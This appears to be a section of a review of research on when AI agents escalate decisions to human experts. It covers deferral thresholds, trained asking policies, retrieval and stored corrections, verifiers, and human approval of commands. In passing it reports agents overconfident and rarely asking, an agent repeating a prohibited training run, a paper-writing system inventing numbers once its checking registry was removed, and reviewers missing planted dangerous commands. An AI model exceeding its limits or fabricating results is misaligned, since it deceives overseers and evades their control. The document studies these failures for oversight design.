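DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds at which models escalate a decision to a person when nobody tells them the costs. They used records of real decisions, such as whether a hotel guest canceled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each prompt included a hint with a stated accuracy, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case. By comparing the choices each model made with hints of different accuracy, they estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

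| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would usually escalate even with a hint that was always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the right one depends on costs that the prompt didn't specify. But an operator who replaced GPT-5 nano with GPT-5 mini and kept the same instructions would lower the threshold by 38 points, and might notice only that the expert was getting fewer questions. Caution also didn't vary consistently with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

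The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing its new escalation rate with its earlier ones. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method assumes that a model treats its own confidence the way it treats a stated accuracy, which may not be true. GPT-5 mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

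Telling the models the penalties for errors and escalations helped them choose between acting and escalating, mainly when they also reasoned at length. The test penalized an error four times as heavily as an escalation, so the right choice was to act only when the chance of being correct was above 75%. The table shows how often the models chose correctly.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
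| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning improved the decisions further. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, compute the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made nearly every decision correctly, including those about films, which the training examples did not cover.

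Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84% on the two datasets used for this test. The model made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. The 84% average overstates its ability because it includes cases where errors and escalations differ so much in how bad they are that almost any estimate leads to the right decision. When an error was four times as bad as an escalation, the score was only 48% to 68%. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, and in most pipelines nobody supplies that number.

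Long runs make the estimate even harder. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. A confidence threshold that works on average could therefore fail near the end, when the agent may be about to send or publish something.

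### HILA: learning when to ask and learning from the answer

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, trained agents to choose when to ask and to need less help over time. In the main version of their system, HILA, three agents work on the same question for three rounds. Each agent sees its own latest solution and those of the others, and picks one of three actions:

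- EVAL adopts another agent's solution.
- CREATE writes a new solution.
- DEFER asks the expert and uses the expert's solution.

The first part of the training teaches the agents when to ask. For each recorded situation, the system tries all the available actions and scores the results. A right answer earns one point. The system subtracts a small penalty for CREATE and a larger one for DEFER, which the researchers varied between 0.1 and 0.5. The training then makes actions more likely if they scored above the average for that situation. This rewards agents for following the threshold rule, with an error counted as a loss of one point. If the penalty for DEFER is 0.2 and the expert is right 90% of the time, deferring earns 0.7 on average, so it is the best choice only when the other actions would earn less. Raising the penalty made the agents ask less often, but too high a penalty could lower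 accuracy, especially on hard problems.

In the second part, whenever an agent defers to the expert, the system saves the problem with the expert's reasoning and answer and trains the model on them. This can reduce how often the agent needs the expert's help with similar problems.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini served as a proxy expert, and the agents ran on a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the share of the agents' decisions that were DEFER.

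| Training | School math (GSM8K) | Contest math (AMC) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2%, 29% | 33.3%, 24% | 68.3%, 19% |
| When to ask | 88.4%, 26% | 32.5%, 20% | 70.5%, 15% |
| When to ask, and the expert's answers | 89.9%, 17% | 35.8%, 12% | 73.6%, 5% |

Training on the expert's answers caused most of the fall in deferral. It improved the model itself, so the agents could ask less often without losing accuracy. With no other agents and no expert, the trained model solved 82.1% of the school math problems, up from 72.8%.

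The deferral figures are percentages of decisions, not of questions. With three agents and three rounds, one question can involve up to nine decisions, so the share of questions on which at least one agent consulted the expert could be much higher than 17%. The share of questions matters more for an expert's workload.

HILA also beat ten methods that had no expert, but only HILA could consult a stronger model, GPT-4o mini. Sending every problem to GPT-4o mini is a more demanding baseline. On contest math, GPT-4o mini alone scored 39.2%, more than HILA scored with its help. Asking selectively saved calls to the stronger model but lost some accuracy.

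### HILA with answers from people

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues replaced the proxy with 20 PhD students from technical fields and economics. The students answered the questions in advance, giving a short idea and a full solution for each, and the system looked up their answers when needed. They never saw the agents' work, so the test covers the value of a person's answer but not of a conversation. For school math and general knowledge, the researchers chose questions to balance cases where the agents agreed, disagreed, or mostly agreed on a wrong answer, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

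| Source of help | School math | Contest math | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, when agents ask | 77.3% | 33.3% | 67.3% |
| People, when agents ask | 78.7% | 61.7% | 75.3% |
| A person's idea at the start, then GPT-4o when agents ask | 78.3% | 34.2% | 79.3% |
| A person's full solution at the start, then GPT-4o when agents ask | 90.7% | 65.8% | 86.7% |
| People's answers without any agents | 95.0% | 97.5% | 88.0% |

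People helped much more than GPT-4o on contest math, where their own answers were far better. A short idea at the start helped with general knowledge but hardly at all with math. Agents given one also asked for help more often than when people answered only on request. Full solutions worked best on all three tests, but each included the final answer, and few experts would solve the whole problem before the agents began.

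The agents also wasted a lot of this help. On contest math, the people's combined answers were 97.5% right, but the system reached only 61.7% when it could ask for them. Either the agents didn't ask on many questions they were getting wrong, or they asked and didn't keep the answer. The second seems to happen, because agents that received a full solution at the start still got a third of the contest problems wrong, though some of those solutions may have been less accurate than the combined answers. The threshold rule assumes that the system uses the expert's answer once it has asked for it.

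### SmartPause and Bayesian self-escalation

HILA's agents choose an action after reading the solutions so far. In other designs, agents ask an expert when a calculated uncertainty score exceeds a threshold.

AutoResearchClaw, which produced its best papers in the mode with six fixed points for expert input, also has SmartPause. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the system estimates its uncertainty at each stage and pauses for the researcher when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's record of approvals, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrides it and continues without pausing at stages the researcher steadily approves. None of the seven schedules in their experiment isolates the effect of SmartPause.

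The weakness of this design is that it learns from the reviewer's actions, which may not reflect whether the work was right. If a tired researcher approves everything, the system learns to stop asking. Once a stage no longer pauses for review, the system receives few new decisions that could show errors have returned, for instance after a change of model.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes a trigger that learns from outcomes instead. A small model writes an answer while a program tracks signs of uncertainty in each token, such as how close the second most likely token came to the first. The program has learned from earlier answers known to be right or wrong how strongly each sign points to success or failure. It estimates the chance that the current answer will be right, starting from the model's usual success rate and updating with every token. If the estimate falls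 too low, the small model stops, and a stronger model takes over with the text so far. The same calculation could also trigger a question to a person.

At the end of the answer, the threshold is *a* − *C*/*W*, as before. Before that, asking sooner saves the cost of finishing the answer, but waiting provides more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, each token cost very little, so the best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the answer and jumped to 75% at the end. A simpler rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over 62% of the tasks at the first token. The simulation has no irreversible steps, though, and an agent about to send an email would have less reason to wait.

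Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens generated, relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Hand over after a complete answer | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Hand over during the answer | 74.7% | 0.98 |

On average, handovers came 29% of the way through the small model's answer. The saving is smaller than it looks because the larger model uses more compute per token. The test also used a fixed threshold instead of the changing one in the theory. If the helper were a person, their time would matter much more than the saved tokens, so the main benefit of interrupting early would be preventing harm.

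The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the small model had failed. Problems that are hard for the agent are often hard for the expert too. An agent that uses the expert's average accuracy for *a* will therefore overestimate how much the expert can help with the cases it is most likely to send.

### Waiting for a question or taking over

An expert can also watch the agent and step in without being asked. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate professional software, compares this approach with letting the agent ask for help, using tasks in the code editor VSCode. An agent that can ask has an extra action for requesting help, and the expert performs the requested step. An expert who monitors the agent watches the screen, takes control after a serious error, and then hands control back. A basic task is a single operation, and a full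 task combines several.

| Model and tasks | Success alone | Success when the agent can ask | Success with takeover | Requests per task | Takeovers per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, full | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 38.9% | 100% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, full | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 0.2 | 3.9 |

Takeover worked far better because the agents hardly ever asked for help. On basic tasks they made no requests, although they failed about half the tasks. The percentages are consistent with samples of 18 basic and 15 full tasks. If those were the sample sizes, each model completed one more task when it could ask. Both models are much less capable than current ones, which may be better at judging when they need help.

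Takeover also uses more of the expert's time than the benchmark reports, because the reported figures leave out the time spent watching. With GPT-5, the expert spent an average of 16.0 seconds operating the computer on a basic task and 47.5 seconds on a full one. Across all the software in the benchmark, a person needs an average of 14.8 seconds to do a basic task from start to finish. The expert may therefore have done most of the work on basic tasks, so the 100% success rate is unsurprising.

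Requests may have produced more additional successes per second of the expert's time than takeovers did. GPT-5's requests took about 2.7 seconds per full task, or 40 seconds in all, for one more success, while takeovers took about 700 seconds for seven more. A single success could easily be luck, but the requests seem to have been of some use and just too few.

### Errors the agent is sure about

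The main objection to letting agents decide when to ask is that a confidently wrong agent will never ask. If the researcher in the financial pipeline reads $71.2 billion from the wrong column, it sees no conflict, so it has no reason to ask the accountant. Making it easier to ask won't help much, because almost any confidence threshold would let an agent that is 99% sure of a wrong figure proceed without asking.

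In Shaikh's simulation, when 30% of the tasks that the small model would fail produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the system was making more mistakes, so an operator who watched only the number of handoffs would have thought it was improving.

One option is to use evidence from outside the agent to decide when it should ask an expert. A program can compare the researcher's figure with the filing, and a coding agent can run tests. These checks work regardless of how confident the agent is, and in the experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the outside hint made near-perfect decisions possible. But they need something to compare the agent's work against, and may not detect a wrong assumption about what the client wanted.

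Disagreement among agents is another possible trigger for asking an expert, and Shaikh suggests agreement between different models as a remedy for confident errors. But agents can share a misunderstanding and so not disagree. Lin and colleagues point out that agents' votes stop being independent evidence once the agents have communicated. A pipeline that relies on disagreement should therefore collect answers before the agents see each other's work, preferably from different models. HILA's agents read one another's solutions before choosing an action, which helps them find a good answer but makes their agreement less informative.

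Random audits can estimate how common errors are among the cases where the agent was confident, which can't be determined from its confidence or the number of questions it asks. They catch few of the errors themselves, since an expert who checks a random 5% of these cases will find only about 5% of the errors. If the expert checks 60 random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%, because a rate of 5% would produce 60 clean cases only about one time in twenty. The operator can use the results to correct the agent's probabilities or raise its threshold. Audits would also give SmartPause fresh evidence about stages that no longer pause. They can be done after the work has gone out to avoid delaying the pipeline, but that is too late to help the cases they examine.

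Where a single error could be very costly, the designer can require approval regardless of the agent's confidence. If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, an agent with a reliable expert should ask unless it is 99% sure. An operator would need about 300 audited cases without an error to be reasonably confident that the agent is right 99% of the time. Few pipelines will have such a record for each kind of decision, so it is simpler to require approval for every payment or every report to a client. This brings back the checkpoint for those actions, with its delay on every run. The designer also has to know which steps are high-stakes. Copying a cost figure from a filing looks harmless, so a rule based on stakes would let it through, and the accountant would have to find the error in the finished report.

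## Retrieval, stored corrections and domain models in place of a live expert

A pipeline has to wait for a live expert, and an agent with high confidence in a wrong answer won't request help. Experts can instead write down part of what they know, or build it into software, so every run can use it without waiting. The four kinds of substitute for a live expert differ mainly in what they can check.

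| Stand-in | What it can check | Where it enters | What an expert must still supply | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from documents or past cases | Agreement with a source | While an agent works, or when another agent checks its claims | The sources, and a decision when they conflict | The source is out of date, or the search returns the wrong passage |
| Stored corrections | Repeats of known mistakes | In an agent's instructions at the start of a run | The corrections, and a decision on when to retire them | The correction doesn't fit the new case, or the mistake is new |
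| Domain models and simulators | Physical or biological plausibility | Between a design and the conclusions drawn from it | Inputs and assumptions | Wrong inputs give a plausible result |
| Formal checkers | Rule-following, or the validity of a proof | Right after an agent writes code, a configuration or a proof | The rules, or the statement to prove | The work follows the rules but isn't what the user wanted |

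In the financial pipeline, retrieval could give the reviewer agent the page of the filing that lists Boeing's cost of goods sold, which would show that the $71.2 billion figure is false. None of the four would show whether the client also wanted a comparison with Airbus, unless someone had written that down.

### What medical pipelines lose without retrieval

Researchers usually measure what a stand-in for the expert contributes by removing it and running the pipeline again. *HeartAgent* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a team of agents that diagnoses heart disease. One agent proposes diagnoses. Two others, a heart specialist and a generalist, suggest additions and deletions, and the first agent then ranks what remains. A fourth agent looks for passages that support each reason.

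Zhou, Yu and colleagues collected 109 guidelines and 10 textbooks for their agents, and experts manually extracted diagnostic criteria, typical symptoms and distinguishing features for more than 100 heart diseases and 41 conditions that resemble them. Without this collection, accuracy on the top three diagnoses fell from 60.0% to 54.5% with a Llama model, and by similar amounts with two others. In relative terms, the quality of the explanations fell by 18.4%, compared with 9.5% for accuracy. The agents could still search the web and 4,000 past cases, so these figures measure what the curated collection adds to other kinds of retrieval.

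Extra text alone doesn't explain such gains. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports a test of a 27-billion-parameter model on 200 diagnostic cases. The model was right in 63.0% of cases with no retrieved knowledge, 64.0% with randomly chosen pages, 67.0% with a standard keyword search, and 75.5% with a method that followed links between pages as the case developed.

*Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated three sources of expertise in a pipeline that recommends antibiotics for hospital patients with pneumonia. The pipeline retrieves the five most similar past patients and their treatment, looks up relevant parts of a clinical guideline, and adds rules written by clinicians on matters such as drug combinations and kidney function. The pipeline's F1 score, which runs from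 0 to 1, combines the share of recommended drugs that were right with the share of right drugs that were recommended.

| Sources available | Choice of drug | Drug and dose |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.811 | 0.754 |
| All but the guideline | 0.784 | 0.712 |
| All but the clinicians' rules | 0.743 | 0.647 |
| All but similar cases | 0.716 | 0.595 |
| Clinicians' rules only | 0.723 | 0.623 |
| Guideline only | 0.645 | 0.564 |
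| Similar cases only | 0.625 | 0.566 |
| None | 0.491 | 0.408 |

Removing the similar cases lowered performance the most, but the clinicians' rules were the most useful source when used alone, providing nearly three quarters of the total gain in choosing drugs. Both can be true because the sources partly duplicate each other. The test had only 70 patients, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain, but the gap between using all three sources and using none is much too large to be chance.

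Doctors then reviewed 45 of the pipeline's errors and judged two potentially unsafe. In both, the model had given too little weight to liver or kidney function, which the clinicians' rules covered. The pipeline put those rules into the prompt as text, which a model can fail to follow. A program that calculated the maximum dose and blocked anything above it would be harder to bypass.

### How retrieval goes wrong

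The most obvious danger is that the source may be out of date. The pneumonia pipeline used a 2016 Chinese guideline for patients treated between 2019 and 2024. Antibiotic resistance, available drugs and guidelines all change, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules and guideline data will need continuing maintenance.

Sources can also disagree. *ARCagent* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about chronic fatigue syndrome. Its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.9% without guidelines, but the guidelines were also the main source of conflicting advice. If two guidelines conflict, a search engine will return both, and an expert can decide which one a clinic follows.

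A model may also overlook relevant text when it is mixed with other text. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* reports that adding similar cases to long, unstructured patient records barely improved an 8-billion-parameter model's summaries. The same cases helped much more after the system condensed the records into a short chronology.

HeartAgent's fourth agent uses retrieval to check claims rather than to supply ideas. In one set of 571 explanations that people reviewed, 94 had no real support in the medical texts. The agent found no reference for 63 of these, a detection rate of 67%, and attached an unsuitable reference to the other 31. It also failed to find support for 96 correct explanations, often because the patient's record and the textbooks used different words. For example, a record might give the area of a heart valve as 0.6 cm², while a guideline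 refers to valvular stenosis. If the pipeline sent a cardiologist every explanation that lacked a reference, 60% would be false alarms.

Retrieval may also add less to stronger models. *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, a study in rheumatology, found that small models gained more from retrieval than large ones, which already contained more of the relevant knowledge. Most of the medical results above come from models well below the current best, so the losses could be smaller today. But general training cannot supply the contents of a particular patient's record or a company's unpublished accounts.

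### Corrections that become rules

Guidelines contain a profession's general knowledge, to which an expert's corrections can add what a particular pipeline tends to get wrong. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, explains how such corrections can change an agent's behavior without retraining the model. In the paper, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the dimensions of a steel shelf bracket from a single photograph, simulated its behavior under load and wrote an engineering report, all in 22 minutes and for about $1.

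An engineer's corrections then enter the system in three steps:

1. The engineer measures the real bracket and marks the wrong estimates. The agent had put the arm at 125 mm, for instance, and it was 150 mm.
2. For each error, a program adds a rule to the memory of the agent responsible. The rule tells the agent to prefer the true value over its estimate for similar inputs.
3. If the same kind of error keeps coming back, the program adds a general instruction to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it gets on every run.

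People can read and delete these rules, which is an advantage over retraining. But Wilke ran only one iteration, and the paper reports the first estimates and the engineer's measurements without a second run using the new rules, so there is no evidence that the rules improve anything.

The rule in step 2 may also be too specific. Preferring 150 mm over 125 mm is right for this bracket but wrong for a similar one whose arm really is 125 mm. A more useful rule is probably that the agent should ask for a measurement when a photograph has no ruler, because it can't determine the length from the image. An engineer could write that rule immediately, whereas the program would have to infer it from repeated errors.

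Matching a stored rule to the right situation is difficult in general. *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (2026) describes an agent for hospital records that retrieves stored procedures according to its current state. When it searched by that state alone, a short message such as "search successful" could retrieve the drug procedure during an unrelated task, causing a failure from which the run could not recover. Including the user's original request in the search reduced these errors.

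### How quickly lessons should fade

AutoResearchClaw, the pipeline that writes research papers, keeps a store of lessons from earlier runs. They come from failed experiments, changes of direction, failed verification and any feedback people gave at its pauses. Each lesson has a category, a severity between 0 and 1, and a recommended remedy. A new run retrieves lessons by category and ranks them by a weight that falls with age:

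**w = s × 2^(−t / T)**

Here *s* is the severity, *t* is the lesson's age, and *T* is the half-life, 30 days by default. After 45 days, a lesson with severity 0.8 has weight 0.8 × 2^(−1.5) = 0.28, so it would rank just below a new lesson with severity 0.3.

Liu and colleagues tried several half-lives for stored lessons, and 30 days gave the best results. With a half-life of 7 days, useful lessons faded too soon. With no decay, contradictory advice had built up after more than 15 runs.

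However, a lesson's age is a crude guide to whether it still holds. Advice to avoid a missing software package becomes wrong once someone installs it, but the formula treats it the same as advice to repeat a noisy experiment, which never becomes wrong. The formula could also discard the lessons that work best. If a lesson prevents a failure, the failure won't produce a new lesson, so the old one fades until the failure can happen again.

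Without the lesson store, mean paper quality fell from 5.62 to 5.14 out of 10, the number of finished papers from ten to nine, and the number accepted from three to two. These figures use the best of three runs per topic, and a difference of one paper could easily be luck. Stored advice can also do some damage. The system's "Learned Skills" text leaked into the body of 9 of the 20 papers that Liu and colleagues audited.

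### Storing an expert's method, or changing the model

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe a system from their company, Pheo, that stores both an expert's corrections and an explicit description of how the expert works. It keeps the corrections as pairs of better and worse answers, which it retrieves for later tasks. It produces the description from the expert's existing material during structured onboarding. The description is useful because a correction identifies what was wrong in one case, while the expert's method may cover cases that nobody has corrected yet.

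In a small test, answers based on plain retrieval from the expert's material scored 0.717 out of 1, and answers from the explicit method scored 0.957. The explicit method's score fell to 0.930 when users asked about new topics, mainly because the advice became less practical. A language model scored the answers using a rubric that included whether they reflected the expert's style and way of deciding. The onboarding supplied exactly that information, so the explicit method was almost guaranteed to score higher. The test covers one body of material and 40 to 60 questions, and it doesn't measure what the stored corrections add.

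The system gives an agent more autonomy on a skill as corrections become rarer, if a person approves. Weber and Taneja recognize that corrections also become rarer when the reviewer stops checking, a flaw SmartPause shares. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether the reviewer notices.

Another option is to train the corrections into the model, as HILA did with its expert's answers. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested this on a simple fault, agents asking for clarification when the request was already clear. A program imitating a supervisor supplied the corrections. Training only the part of the network responsible for the decision worked reliably on one of five models. On three others, ordinary training on the corrected examples worked and the narrower method failed. On the fifth, the result varied between attempts. Two rules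 meant to predict which method would suit a model both failed.

In one test, a written instruction was worse than no instruction because it increased the supervisor's workload. Amazon's research agent repeated a prohibited training run at least six times. Both cases are warnings for any system that stores corrections as text. After adding a rule, an operator needs to test whether it changed the agent's behavior.

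### Simulators and specialist software

Documents and corrections describe what people already know, while a simulator can predict the outcome of a case nobody has seen, such as how a new bracket bends or how a bacterium grows without a certain gene.

Some tasks can't be done without specialized software. Liu and colleagues gave AutoResearchClaw 20 science topics: ten in particle physics, seven in biology and three in statistics. Its physics agent had programs that simulate particle collisions, and its biology agent had models of cell metabolism. Two competing systems, AIDE-ML and AI Scientist v2, couldn't install the software and produced no valid result on any of the 17 physics and biology topics.

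| System | Biology | Statistics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.489 |
| AIDE-ML | Failed | 0.452 | Failed |
| AI Scientist v2 | Failed | 0.418 | Failed |

Liu and colleagues never ran AutoResearchClaw without the software, so this comparison doesn't isolate the software's contribution. Even on statistics, which needed no special simulator, the other two systems scored about half as much as AutoResearchClaw. The published overall score of 0.867 also looks too high. Averaging the columns over 20 topics gives at most 0.70, while 0.867 matches an average of seven biology runs, two statistics runs and one physics run.

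Other people had already done the engineering work that Liu and colleagues say their design avoids for each new field. Physicists and biologists wrote the simulators, and the physics agent's skills came from an earlier project on particle collisions.

*SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark for building models in the engineering program Simulink, provides a better-controlled test. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten tasks, each from a different engineering field, and then removed some or all of its tools. Performance fell sharply even when the agent could still build and compile models but not run them. Without any of the toolset, it scored lower on eight of the ten tasks. The agent had done well on all ten with its full toolset, but some of those results were probably lucky, so the test somewhat exaggerates the loss. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) also found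 that domain users judged agents' answers too vague to use when the agents had no simulator.

### A correct simulation of the wrong bracket

A simulator computes the consequences of its inputs but cannot check them against the real object. In Wilke's test, five of the ten dimensions compared lay outside the range the agent had considered plausible. None of the pipeline's four quality gates sent the work back. One gate compared the simulation with hand calculations, but those used the same wrong dimensions, so the two broadly agreed.

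The agent estimated that the bracket's arm was 125 mm long and 2.5 mm thick, but it was 150 mm long and 3.0 mm thick. In the standard formula for a loaded arm, bending stress is proportional to length divided by thickness squared, so the agent's figure of 480 megapascals should have been 400. The limit was 133 megapascals, so the bracket fails either way. Deflection depends on the cube of the length-to-thickness ratio, and the errors cancel because both estimates were too low by the same proportion.

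The pipeline reached the right verdict by luck. With the thickness error alone, it would have overstated the deflection by 73%. An engineer with a ruler could have fixed the problem in a minute, while more computing power would not have helped. Wilke points out that the gates that interpret the results run on the same language model as the agents they check.

A language model trained on a specialist field is another kind of domain model, but it doesn't remove the need for retrieval. Without its curated collection, HeartAgent lost 5.1 points when it ran on MedGemma, a medical model, and 5.5 when it ran on Llama, a general-purpose one. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested four medically trained models. Their average accuracy rose from 67% to 75% when they could search and reason in several steps, but ordinary online retrieval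 made no significant difference.

### A network configuration that passes the verifier

Formal checkers are the strictest of the four stand-ins. They apply exact rules and give the same verdict every time, and the agent can't talk them out of it. Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, combine one with retrieval and with human input. Their system lets people configure a computer network by describing what they want. It includes three points for human input:

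- When the agent looks up the current state of the network, it checks with the user that it has understood the request.
- Before it writes the configuration, it can ask for missing details.
- After the verifier has accepted the configuration, the user reviews it.

In one example, a user asks for connections between several switches. The agent suggests a range of network addresses, but the user prefers a different one, a preference the agent could not have found in the documentation. The agent writes the configuration, the verifier returns an error, and the agent looks up the relevant rule and adds a missing entry. The verifier then accepts the result, and the user confirms it.

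In the experiment, Lin, Zhou and Yu ran 13 requests from network operators three times each, with no people in the pipeline. Experts judged whether the final configurations were correct.

| Setup | Correct configurations |
|---|---|
| Verifier without retrieval | 0% |
| Retrieval without verifier | 33.3% |
| Both, with the network's state as raw files | 46.2% |
| Both, with the network's state described in words | 76.9% |

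The two stand-ins, retrieval and the verifier, correct different failures. Without retrieval, the agent invented details of the network, which would make even a perfectly written configuration useless. Two thirds of the configurations broke the rules of the language when the verifier was removed.

Most of the errors left in the best setup were syntactically valid, such as inconsistent addresses, a device without a configuration, or a missing rule to block traffic. A syntax checker accepts a network with no rule to block traffic, because an operator might want such a network. The user's final review is supposed to catch these errors, but the intended users aren't network experts and may not notice that a rule is missing. Lin, Zhou and Yu suggest adding verifiers for more properties of the network, though an expert would have to specify what must always be true for each one.

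Proof checkers show the same limit more clearly. They can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

### Real numbers that answer no question

AutoResearchClaw formally checks the numbers in a paper against a registry. While an experiment runs, the system records every value the experiment produces, including averages and the results of individual repetitions. The writing agent can read this registry but can't change it. After the agent drafts the paper, a program extracts every number and looks for it in the registry under the right experimental condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the paper is rejected. Elsewhere, the program replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder.

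When Liu and colleagues removed the registry, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of the five contained values that did not appear in any measurement record. That left two accepted papers without invented numbers, compared with three when the registry was in place. An operator who watched only the acceptance rate would have concluded that the registry made the system worse.

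The registry checks whether a number is real but not whether it is meaningful, so it did not stop the cross-validation study with eight identical results. None of the 51 measures it held for that run distinguished one method from another.

The scripted human guidance guarded against this kind of empty comparison, in which every condition scores the same, but the relevant expertise was already in AutoResearchClaw's software. Its instructions told the coding agent to run a small pilot first and adjust the experiment if the scores were identical. A separate checker also flagged the identical results, but nothing forced the run to stop.

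A designer could fix this failure by turning the warning into an automatic check that blocks the run. The rule would need care because two good methods can give the same result, and a person might have to decide the doubtful cases. The check would also miss other meaningless comparisons, such as one in which the methods differ only because one got more data, until someone wrote a rule for them. An expert who asks whether the experiment answers the question can catch both problems.

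### Whether expertise scales better when written once

Written expertise costs a lot at the start and little per run, so its value depends on volume. In the earlier example, the accountant's check after the researcher is worth 24.5 per report after subtracting the cost of her time. Suppose she instead writes rules that catch half of the errors, rather than the three quarters her check catches, and that writing and maintaining them costs 1,000 a month. The rules are then worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 95 = 19 per report before that monthly cost. All these numbers are invented.

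| Reports per month | Accountant checks up to 50 | Rules check all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | −50 |
| 117 | 1,225 | 1,223 |
| 500 | 1,225 | 8,500 |

The accountant checks any single report better than the rules do, but she has time for only 50. At 500 reports a month, the rules are worth about seven times as much as her checks. She could still add something by reviewing 50 reports after the rules have run. If whether she misses an error is independent of whether the rules miss it, each review is worth about 10, less than half its value without the rules.

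A mistake in a stored rule can also affect more reports than the same mistake made by a live expert. If one bad rule adds an error to 5% of the 500 reports each month, it affects 25 reports and costs 2,500. The same misunderstanding by the accountant would affect only the 50 reports she sees. An outdated rule can also cause errors unnoticed, because the pipeline still runs smoothly. Random audits and planted errors would reveal the problem, but both take an expert's time.

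Stored expertise did worse than live experts in the one direct comparison among these studies. On 100 patient records, two cardiologists working together scored 65.0% on the top three diagnoses, while HeartAgent running on a Llama model scored 59.7%. The cardiologists did best when they could also use HeartAgent. A newer model might close the gap, but a hospital would still need people to write the next version of the guidelines.

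New corrections also depend on experts continuing to examine the work. Wilke's memory rules start with an engineer who measures the bracket, and the pneumonia rules came from clinicians who treat the disease. If a pipeline does so well that people stop examining its output, it will keep avoiding its old mistakes, but nobody will write rules for new ones.

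## Whether reviewers catch errors and make the right corrections

Expert review can fail because the reviewer misses an error or because the reviewer's change doesn't improve the answer. An accountant might approve the false $71.2 billion figure without looking at it, or replace a correct figure with a wrong one because she remembers an older version of the filing. The checkpoint formula accounts for missed errors through the detection rate *d*, but not for bad corrections. The health technology study assumed that reviewers make neither mistake.

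### Approving commands one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent in a test environment. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous could run. The same commands also went to a classifier that automatically blocks actions it rates as risky.

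| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so combining their decisions with the check would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as they handled more requests. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline could be because people who click quickly get through more requests, so they make up more of the later results. In the financial example, the check after the researcher is worth 24.5 per report at a detection rate of 75%. It would be worth 1.2 at 13.6% and would lose 2.1 at 5%.

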